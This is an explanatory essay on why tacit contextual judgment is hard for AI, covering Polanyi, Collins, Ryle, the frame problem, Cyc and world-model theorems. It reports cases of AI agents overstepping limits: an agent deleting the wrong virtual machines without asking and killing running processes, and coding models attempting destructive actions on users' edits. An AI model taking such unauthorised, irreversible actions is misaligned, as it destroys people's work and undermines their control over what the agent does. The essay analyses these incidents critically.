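# Tacit contextual judgment in AI systems: why it is hard to acquire and whether it can be learned from data

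## What is tacit contextual judgment?

Tacit contextual judgment is the ability to act sensibly when instructions do not fully cover a situation, using knowledge that people have mostly never put into words. Philosophers and sociologists have studied it for decades in cyclists, doctors and laboratory scientists. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because companies give AI systems ordinary office and programming work, where instructions are short and leave much unstated.

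Suppose a manager tells a new employee to clear out the old files on the shared drive. He doesn't say how old a file must be, or mention that the finance team opens a six-year-old folder every March and that a spreadsheet in daily use draws its figures from a file nobody has edited since 2021. The employee may not know these facts either, but she knows that old files are often still needed, so she checks who owns a folder before she touches it. She knows that she can undo a move to an archive but probably not a permanent deletion. She also has some idea of what the manager would mind. He wants free space or a tidier list of folders, and he would rather answer two questions now than find out next spring that the tax records are gone.

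She is using contextual judgment, which is the ability to choose well when the instructions and visible facts do not settle what to do. Part of that judgment is predicting that the deletion will break the spreadsheet. To do this she needs a world model, an internal representation from which a person or a system can predict what follows from an action or event. A world model need not be a picture or a set of sentences, and it can be good in one area and poor in another. For example, a technician might predict exactly what a delete command does to a disk but have no idea how it will affect colleagues.

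Knowledge and good judgment also don't always go together. A newcomer who knows almost nothing about the office can judge well by asking first, and a veteran who knows who uses every folder can still be careless.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person acts on but has not stated, and often cannot fully state. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell."

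Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already explained how this is possible. A cyclist relies on many small muscular adjustments while attending to the ride as a whole. Polanyi called awareness of the adjustments subsidiary and awareness of the ride focal, and argued that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A rider who concentrates on the separate movements loses the coordination between them. So a person can ride well but give a vague or even false account of how they do it. Recognising a face works the same way. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others.

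Polanyi also argued that teaching a skill always leaves a gap, in response to the objection that people can tell what they know because they teach skills to each other. The pupil must close this gap by his own effort, and in doing so he discovers something the teacher could not say. Medical students, for example, read about the symptoms of diseases in textbooks but learn to apply that knowledge at the bedside. Analyzing a skill narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. A study may identify several of a swimmer's movements, but the learner must still find the knack of combining them.

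This answer matters for machines because it means that people acquire tacit knowledge all the time without anyone stating it, so knowledge that nobody can write down can still be learned. Polanyi's slogan helps explain why programmers had such trouble writing judgment into rules, but it does not by itself rule out a machine that learns the same knowledge from examples.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

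Polanyi's term covers different kinds of knowledge, and whether someone can encode a piece of tacit knowledge may depend on its kind. The sociologist of science Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). His first paper on the subject, in 1974, described how scientists learned to build a new type of laser.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell others but happen not to. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the listener needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind, but a newcomer still had to spend time with them to learn it. The finance team's March habit is also relational tacit knowledge, since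 anyone on the team would mention it if asked.

Some tests of "tacit knowledge" in AI systems seem to measure mainly this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with one of the company's programming models, describes a set of biology questions that are obscure to anyone outside the field. To answer them, a person would have to track down the relevant papers' authors or know people who do the work. A good score would show that a model had picked up facts that experts rarely publish, but it would show less about the other two kinds.

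Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins holds that science can make it explicit in principle. Physics can explain cycling, but riders cannot compute fast enough to steer by it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disputes this, arguing that such knowledge cannot be put into writing at all, however much is recorded. This would rule out Collins's implication that better recording and faster computers should eventually make it explicit. But the paper's title credits language models with unexplainable capabilities, so even this stronger view limits what can be described rather than what can be learned. Somatic knowledge matters a great deal for robots, but hardly at all for an agent that only sorts files.

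Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people hold it by taking part in that society. Balancing on the bicycle is somatic, while riding it through traffic is collective, because traffic depends on what road users expect of each other. In Collins's other example, engineers can mechanise much of what a master baker does, but he argues that they cannot mechanise the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. On the shared drive, the collective part includes what "old" means in this office, and whether moving a colleague's folder without telling them is normal or rude. Collins says nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he allows that someone may produce a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow.

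The three kinds are hard to sort in practice because they usually occur together and feel alike to the person learning them. They are also a risky guide to what machines will never do. Lowney (2026) recalls in *The Rise of the Machine* that Collins had argued that computers would not drive cars through traffic to a destination, since that takes social knowledge, and cars now do so. Lowney, a philosopher who works on Polanyi, objects that Collins concedes too easily that bodily skill can be made explicit, but he does not conclude that the social category is empty. He thinks the same irreducible integration of clues occurs at every level from the body upwards, and that neural networks show something very like it. On this view, a machine's success at a skill would not prove that anybody had made the skill explicit. Collins's division is still useful for asking, of each missing piece of knowledge,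 what someone would have to record, or let a system practise, for the system to get it.

### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, which store what the model has learned.

Training starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, split into words and parts of words. The model takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. According to the *International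 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, models go through billions or trillions of examples at this stage, which takes weeks or months.

Nobody tells the model what a shared drive is, but many people have written to help forums after emptying the wrong folder. A model that has captured what tends to happen next will predict their sentences better than one that hasn't. Training a model to predict text therefore pushes it, to some degree, to capture how the world works. The extent of this effect is one of the main disputes.

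The model from this stage continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that earn reward. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5.3-Codex one small piece of judgment. Its programming models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made mid-task. So during training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. OpenAI's example of a simple instruction that can hide data-destroying commands is "clean the folder".

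A trained model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it is in use. The context window, which is the text and other input available to the model when it answers, changes from one job to the next.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email. A model by itself only produces output, so an agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding".) The harness puts the instruction and a description of the available tools into the context window. The model responds with a request, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the context window, the model makes its next request, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished.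 A harness can also set limits. *Codex as a platform*, by Bonamy and Choi, describes how the open-source harness for OpenAI's programming agent keeps the model within configured boundaries and handles requests for approval. If a harness requires a person's approval before every deletion, part of the judgment stays with that person.

Something close to the shared-drive case has happened inside OpenAI. In the system card for its 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that a user authorised an agent to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent could not find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. This is a single incident, summarised by an automated monitor,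 and OpenAI says the absolute rate of such behaviour is low. OpenAI attributes the general pattern to overeagerness and to treating actions as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited them.

### Where the missing knowledge might be

Knowledge relevant to a task can be in the context window, in the weights, or somewhere the system can't reach. When an agent clears the drive, the context window might hold the file names, their dates and a written policy on how long to keep records. The weights might hold the general fact that companies must keep tax documents for years. Perhaps only one colleague knows that she uses a certain folder every March.

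The same mistake can have different causes. If the policy was in the context window and the agent deleted the tax records anyway, it had the information and did not use it. If the model never learned the fact about tax law in training, a better-trained model might do better. If only a colleague knows about the March habit, even a very skilled agent could not discover it from the folder, and the sensible course is to ask or to choose a reversible step. The virtual-machine incident looks at least partly like the first case, since the user had given the three names and the running processes suggested that somebody might be using the other machines.

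The boundaries are not fixed either. An agent with email access can write to the colleague, and her reply brings the fact into its context window. Much of the practical work with agents is moving knowledge in this way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built a software product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. Lopopolo writes that, from the agent's point of view, "anything it can't access in-context while running effectively ...", including what is in chat threads and people's heads. The team therefore put its decisions into files that the agent could open.

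Taken literally, the remark leaves out the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Lopopolo notes that agents work more easily with long-established technologies, partly because the training data covers them well. But he is surely close to right about facts specific to one team and one product. Writing everything down in a single large instruction file did not work for his team, because the file crowded out the task and many of its rules soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a guide of roughly 100 lines that points to other documents. This is a company's account of its own product, and Lopopolo cautions against assuming that the results will carry over to other projects without similar investment.

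### Three claims in one

Sceptics of AI judgment often argue that these systems don't understand the world, so they can't be trusted with anything that nobody has spelled out. This argument contains at least three claims, and whether one is true doesn't settle whether the others are.

- Judgment needs a model of reality beyond the immediate context.
- Current AI systems lack such a model, or have one and fail to use it.
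- Data cannot supply what is missing.

The first claim is about what good action requires. A system that acted well across many unfamiliar situations without such a model would refute it, and a proof that reliable competence implies a world model would support it.

The second claim is about present systems, so a new release could change whether it is true. Its two parts also need separate tests. A researcher could ask a model what might go wrong when someone clears out a shared drive, then tell the same model to clear one out, with the tools it needs and no further guidance. If the model lists the risks in the first test but deletes files without checking in the second, it had the knowledge and didn't use it, and training on more text about shared drives would probably not help. If it can't name the risks at all, more or better training data might help. A fair test also has to establish what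 the system could have found out, because failing to guess a fact that exists only in somebody's head doesn't show that its world model is poor.

The third claim is the strongest and the hardest to test, since "cannot" is much stronger than "has not so far". It also depends on what counts as data. Developers can use text, record experts at work, or let a system learn from the results of its own actions, and failure with one source does not show that the others will fail. A person could accept the first two claims, reject this one, and expect ordinary progress to solve the problem. Someone else could accept it only for collective tacit knowledge, which is roughly the focus of Collins and Thorne (2026) in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They argue that scientists decide which papers to ignore largely through tacit knowledge built up in talk within closed groups of experts,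 and that language models "cannot or do not currently" have access to that talk. If the problem is only that models do not currently have access, recordings of the conversations might be enough to fix it.

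## Why could judgment not be written down as rules?

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers in artificial intelligence tried to give computers judgment by writing down what a sensible person knows in a formal language, so that a program could draw conclusions from it. For the shared drive, a programmer might begin with the rule "do not delete files that people still need". The program can't apply this rule until it can tell which files people need, so the programmer adds that a file counts as needed if somebody has opened it in the past year. That saves the folder the finance team opens every March, but it also saves thousands of files that only the virus scanner has opened, and it may lose records the company must keep for a future tax inspection. Each repair needs another rule, and somebody has to judge when that rule applies.

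### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) that this series has no end. He was attacking the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider some statement about how to act.

If a chess player had to consider a good maxim before finding a good move, as this view holds, she would never get to move. Considering maxims can itself be done well or badly, since a poor player may call to mind one that has nothing to do with the position. To do it well, she would first have to consider another maxim about which maxims to consider, and so on without end. A second regress arises when she applies the maxim. Even with the right one in mind, she has to see what it requires on this particular board. If she needs another statement to tell her that, she must then apply that statement too.

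Ryle imagined a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them correctly and still plays badly. Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this as another premise but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows.

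Ryle concluded that knowing a rule is being able to do something, and that people can have the ability long before anyone states the rule. His examples in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) were the wit who makes good jokes but has no recipe for them, and the people who reasoned soundly before Aristotle set out the rules of inference. While Polanyi held that skilled people cannot tell us everything they know, Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person succeeds, but that a listener could have the whole explanation and still lack the skill.

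Some philosophers, known as intellectualists, still hold that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. They reply that people often act on what they know without considering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door, without thinking about doors. If knowledge can work automatically like this, the regress stops. *Problems with Intellectualism*, which answers Jason Stanley's version of the reply, counters that automatic mechanisms can't adequately explain skilful action. Julia Tanney makes the related objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that if a hidden mechanism produces the right response, its success is what needed explaining.

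Computers illustrate the intellectualist reply. A processor carries out an instruction because of how its circuits work, without consulting a further instruction, so the regress doesn't prove that a rule-following machine must fail. But a rule such as "keep what people need" does nothing until somebody breaks it down into steps the machine can carry out, and that person supplies the judgment. A programmer can do this completely for sorting a list of names. Ryle's argument doesn't show whether anyone could do it for everyday life, and the people who tried soon had difficulty.

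### The frame problem

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that could reason in formal logic from facts about the world to a plan of action. In one test case, they tried to prove that if one person looks up another's number and dials it, the two will end up in conversation. The proof failed at first because they had stated that the caller has a telephone, but had not ruled out that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book.

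A smaller case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, shows how such assumptions multiply. A program has two rules:

- After somebody paints an object a certain colour, the object has that colour.
- After somebody moves an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

Suppose object A is red and in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that A is now blue and in the garden. But the program's two rules, one for painting and one for moving, only allow it to conclude that A is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer therefore needs two more rules, called frame axioms, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

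McCarthy and Hayes noted that for *n* actions and *m* properties that can change, a programmer might have to write *n* × *m* statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Suppose an office program knows 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five of them. The programmer writes 500 statements about what changes and 99,500 about what doesn't. No manager would think to tell a new employee that moving one file to an archive doesn't change the file's contents, any other file on the drive, the printer settings or the date of the next board meeting.

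People seem to manage with a single default assumption, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this default, because its conclusions stand whatever else one learns later, and the default has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as an object changing color because it was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers spent much of the late 1980s and early 1990s on logics that let a program withdraw a conclusion. Another approach keeps classical logic and writes one statement for each property, covering everything that can change it. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits these "successor state axioms" with solving the problem of representation, and treats inferring what stays the same as a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls the technical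 frame problem "more-or-less solved", so using the frame problem to refute artificial intelligence requires a different version of it.

### Deciding what is relevant

McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could go wrong with a phone call. For example, the page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, or the person at the other end may suddenly fall ill. A programmer could write an exception for each, but someone could always think of more. McCarthy and Hayes proposed an operator meaning "normally", so that the program would infer that dialling leads to a conversation unless it held a statement to the contrary. They warned that the idea was very tentative. The operator would work if somebody had told the program that the phone system was down, but it would not help the program infer that last night's storm was a reason to check.

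Philosophers developed this into a general problem about relevance. For example, a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences might take a cup out of a cupboard. It must then update the cup's location but not the room temperature, and if a spoon was resting in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. Checking every sentence after every movement is hopeless if the robot knows as much as a person does. It could check only the relevant sentences, but relevance depends on what it is doing. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. So it needs rules for recognising which context it is in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that it can recognise a context only by picking out relevant features, which it must interpret in some broader context, so the programmer "is faced with a regress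 of contexts".

Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding what is relevant. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to realise that bananas and mandolins matter to the question. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and called the problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

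Fodor also showed that the default assumption of "no change" depends on which properties someone chooses to track. He defined every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes every particle. The assumption that most things stay the same holds only for a sensible list of properties, and in a hand-written program a person has already drawn up that list.

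The AI researcher Drew McDermott replied that people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do, so a program may stop looking for them early and still be as good as we are. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle where the program should stop. For practical purposes McDermott's standard is surely the right one, since an agent that missed only what a careful colleague would miss would be good enough for most offices. But Fodor's answer still matters because a programmer has to write the stopping point into the program.

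### Dreyfus on experts and bodies

Dreyfus thought that the regress of contexts came from a mistaken picture of the mind, in which a person starts with neutral facts and then works out which matter. In his view, some features of a situation already stand out to a skilled person. He and his brother Stuart described how learners begin with rules and gradually leave them behind. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the hill, the traffic and the sound of the engine without consulting any rule.

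His second claim was that this responsiveness depends on having a body. A thirsty person with hands sees a cup as something to pick up and drink from, without having to infer this from a description of its shape. But he did not think giving a machine a body was enough. He objected that Rodney Brooks's early robots, which reacted directly to their surroundings without stored descriptions, "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

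The two claims are independent. If experts respond without consulting rules, that is an objection to rule-based programs but not to systems trained on examples, which don't apply written rules either. The claim about bodies would be an objection to any language model, however it was trained. It is also harder to test, because language models learn from text by people who have bodies and have written a great deal about physical objects such as cups.

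### Expert systems and Cyc

The most useful hand-written programs avoided open-ended situations. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field, usually as if-then rules. Stanford's MYCIN, from the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and suggest antibiotics. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists and working through cases with them. This was so slow that people in the field called the problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Specialists could often judge a case much more easily than they could explain their judgment, and engineers found many exceptions to a rule only when the program made a mistake.

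Even good rules left out knowledge that specialists would not think to mention. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy wrote that MYCIN would treat a patient who had cholera bacteria in the intestines with two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The patient would die of cholera long before the course ended. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too, so MYCIN was useful only to someone who already had the common sense it lacked.

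Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply that common sense by hand. His team entered facts too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things once they are dead. Over the following decades, they and their successors entered millions of statements. The results disappointed many in the field. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* refers to the "huge resources" that went into Cyc and its "rather unimpressive results", and quotes a 2001 description of it as one of the most controversial endeavours in the history of artificial intelligence.

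Cyc's failure doesn't prove that a larger project would also have failed, and nobody knows how many statements common sense would take. But besides more statements, Cyc needed a way to apply them to real problems. Without one, a machine is like Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxims but can't apply them, however many statements it stores.

### Polanyi's paradox

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to argue that computers take over the tasks people can spell out, because a programmer has to spell out a task before a computer can do it. Computers took over much of bookkeeping early because it follows explicit procedures. Cleaning a hotel room, which is poorly paid, and persuading a client, which is well paid, both resisted automation because they depend on knowledge that people can't put into procedures. Autor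 used this difference to explain why jobs in the middle of the wage range had been disappearing faster than jobs at either end.

The prediction assumes that a task can't be programmed if nobody can state how it is done. Autor knew that machine learning might make this assumption false, and it has. To build a program that recognises faces, engineers now collect photographs labelled with names, and a training procedure adjusts the program's weights until its answers match the names. People still can't say how they recognise a face, but engineers no longer need them to. They need a large supply of examples instead, which the internet provided.

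McCarthy and Hayes anticipated part of this in 1969. They noted that ordinary language cannot adequately express what people know about recognising a particular face. They also considered creating intelligence without understanding it, by letting programs mutate and compete in a simulation of natural selection. They thought this might succeed but would be dangerous, because the designer might not know how the resulting program worked, and it "might get out of control".

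McCarthy and Hayes were skeptical of the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue, which is close to how developers now train language models. They objected that someone who follows a football match well predicts that a tiring team will start to fumble, not how each flicker of light and shadow will change. A machine that learned from raw experience would first have to turn that experience into useful terms, which they considered harder than anything researchers working on sequence prediction were attempting. Language models avoid much of this work because people have already done it, for example by writing in a match report that a team was tiring. This may explain why prediction has worked so much better than McCarthy and Hayes expected. It also suggests that prediction could fall short on things that people notice and act on but don't write about.

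### Polanyi's revenge

Once learning from examples worked, some researchers began to use it for everything. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati criticised this in *Polanyi's Revenge* (2021), a column in Communications of the ACM. He argued that learning from data makes sense for recognising faces, because nobody can state the rules, but much less sense where people have explicit knowledge and would gladly share it. He cited a paper whose system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that converted their standard operating procedures into training data so that a system could relearn them. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

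Kambhampati thought the habit was unsafe as well as wasteful. A system that forms its own concepts from raw data may share few of them with the people who rely on it, and they can't easily correct it in words. His example was a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgeons' ink marks next to harmless moles. A person could have told it in one sentence to ignore the ink, but it had no way to use the advice.

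Language models have since resolved part of this complaint. A company can now put its procedures into the context window as ordinary prose, and teams that work with agents keep written instruction files for this. But the model still has to apply what it reads, which is a practical form of Ryle's second regress. For example, the OpenAI agent that removed the wrong virtual machines had the three correct names in its instructions. Kambhampati described combining learning with explicit knowledge in a principled way as an open problem.

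### What the arguments leave open

The case against hand-written rules is strong for open-ended work, although it isn't a proof. Ryle's regress shows that a rule is useless without the ability to apply it, and the relevance problem shows why programmers could not supply that ability with more rules. Expert systems worked where somebody could fix the relevant facts in advance. But these arguments only concern knowledge written as sentences. Ryle held that people acquire skills through training: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." Training a neural network on examples is at least closer to inculcating procedures than to imparting truths.

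Ryle also set a standard for intelligence that a trained system might not meet. He would not call a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though it performs its tricks flawlessly. He reserved the word for someone who is ready to notice and correct lapses, and who learns from other people's examples. The seal and the intelligent person can look the same on familiar tasks, so a high score on those tasks is weak evidence of which one a trained system resembles.

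Learning does not automatically solve the problem of relevance either, and some philosophers think the problem arises for neural networks too. Oka (2025) tried to test this in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. Each model acted as a city guide and received ten facts about the city, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse and a park full of mimosa. It had to say which facts mattered for a walk to the library, then adjust the route when a path closed and the visitor also wanted to catch a train to a museum. Several commercial models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored consistently high on Oka's own criteria. The result suggests that these models can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones without anyone writing rules of relevance. But the prompt contained all the candidate facts,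 and Fodor and Dreyfus were worried about situations in which nobody has listed them. For example, an agent clearing a shared drive has to think of the finance team even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

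## Does acting well require a model of the world, and have trained systems learned one?

An agent seems to need some idea of what happens in an office after a folder disappears if it is to think of the finance team unprompted. Researchers have long disagreed about whether agents need such a model of the world. Rodney Brooks, who built the simple robots that Dreyfus criticised, held that the world is its own best model. In his view, a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without storing a description of its surroundings. Engineers have since trained neural networks to handle many different tasks without designing a world model into them. But these networks may have learned one in training, so their success is weaker support for Brooks than it first seemed.

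A proof published in 2025 addresses whether an agent can act well without a world model, and a series of experiments, mostly on small networks, has tested whether trained systems have one.

### The general-agents theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. An observer can recover that model from the agent's choices, without access to its weights.

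The proof concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a probability that never changes. A robot that pushes a stiff door, for example, might have a 0.35 chance of opening it. A world model here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

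Permanently deleting the only copy of a folder would violate that last condition, because no sequence of actions could bring the folder back. The theorem therefore doesn't cover worlds with irreversible actions, and spotting such actions is much of what people call good judgment.

A goal in this world is a state to reach now, in the next step or at some later point. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a broken machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer.

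Richens and colleagues require only that the agent meet a regret bound, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the bound is δ, the agent's chance of reaching a goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. It must meet this standard on every goal up to some depth *n*, but it can be built or trained in any way.

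### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose an observer doesn't know how often a push opens the door, but can watch a capable robot. The observer asks the robot to press either a green or a red button and then push the door 20 times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot can't change the odds of any push, so its only decision is which button to press.

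The observer repeats the request with *k* rising from 0 to 20. When *k* is low, red is the better bet, and when *k* is high, green is. A perfect robot switches at the median number of openings. If the true chance is 0.35, the binomial distribution gives these odds around the switch:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings (green) | Chance of more than *k* openings (red) | A perfect robot presses |
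|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | red |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | red |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | green |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | green |

The robot first presses green at 7, and 7 divided by 20 is 0.35. From this, the observer has learned how the door behaves without touching it.

An imperfect robot may sometimes take the worse bet, but only when the two bets' chances of success are close. If δ is 0.2, the worse bet must be at least 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. No row of the table meets that condition, so the robot still has to switch at 7. If δ is 0.5, either button is acceptable when *k* is 6 or 7. The robot could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer would estimate the probability at 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

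In general, if *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push counts as two subgoals (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting a particular result) and the button adds one, so 20 pushes make a goal of depth 41. With δ at 0.5, the formula allows an error of about 0.15, three times the largest error in the example, because it covers every case. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the depth, so a hundred times as many pushes would cut it to roughly a tenth. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it meets its bound on long enough goals.

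Rare events are the exception. If the door opened only once in a hundred pushes, it would stay shut through 20 pushes about 82 per cent of the time. A perfect robot would press green from the start, as it would if the door were locked, and the observer would estimate the door's chance of opening at zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth need not learn such unlikely transitions. This gap matters for contextual judgment, which often depends on unusual events, such as the one week a year when somebody needs a folder.

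Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model in this sense. They need to know which action is most likely to work now, but not how likely it is to work. A robot that prefers pushing to pulling would behave the same way whether the two actions succeed 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 49 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, an observer cannot narrow down any transition probability from its choices. Brooks's view therefore still holds for agents that look only one step ahead.

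### Randomness and hidden information

The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though doing so has some drawbacks.

An agent that can choose at random may not need to learn as much. If it tosses a coin to decide which button to press, it gets at least half the best achievable success rate, whatever the door is like. So the result for randomising agents holds only when δ is below one half. The permitted error is also larger. For 20 pushes, a true probability of 0.35 and a δ of 0.2, it is about 0.23, compared with 0.12 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

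The extension to hidden information is odder, because even a robot that can't tell where it is could reveal the door's probability. The proof gives the robot unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it might reach the goal without noticing. It only has to know which button to press first. Cifuentes points out that this works only because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal and know nothing about the world. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had limited time. An agent on a shared drive sees only part of the office and has limited time, so the extension gives less assurance about it than the paper's title suggests.

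Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true chance of an opening is 0.35, a perfect robot would choose two failures in a row (0.42) over one opening (0.35), but one opening over three failures in a row (0.27). From these two choices, the observer can tell that the probability is between about 0.32 and 0.38.

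### What the theorem does not settle

The proof shows that a competent agent must have a model of the world. It doesn't show that a system can learn such a model from any given data, whether text, video or its own experience. If the data about some part of the world are too limited to reveal how it works, the theorem implies that no agent trained on them will be general in that part of the world. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. Supporters of the "big world hypothesis" go further, holding that the world will always be too large for an agent to model fully.

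Both sides of the dispute about AI judgment can therefore use the theorem, though it doesn't establish whose premise is right. A sceptic who is sure that text can't supply a world model can infer that systems trained on text will fail at long and varied tasks, while someone who has watched a system succeed at them can infer that it must have learned a model.

The result may also be less surprising than it seems, because the goals in the proof are close to bets, and an agent that bets well at every threshold more or less has to know the odds. It is less clear whether any real agent is competent across the required goals. In the paper's own experiment, agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate model, and its average error fell with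 depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on near-perfect agents, although an office is far more complex than a world of 20 states.

Finally, the proof shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. An agent can also have a good model and still act badly, for example because it makes planning mistakes, and then the observer's method may fail to find the model. Researchers who want to know what a particular network has learned have to examine it in other ways.

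### A board inside a game-playing network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million artificial games, each recorded only as a list of the squares played. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but almost every move the model predicted was legal. It hadn't simply memorised games, because it did nearly as well when trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

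To test whether the model represented the board internally, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe misread fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with roughly a quarter for a probe on an untrained copy of the model. The researchers then changed the model's internal activity until the probe read the same board with one disc flipped. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. The model was evidently using the information to predict moves as well as storing it.

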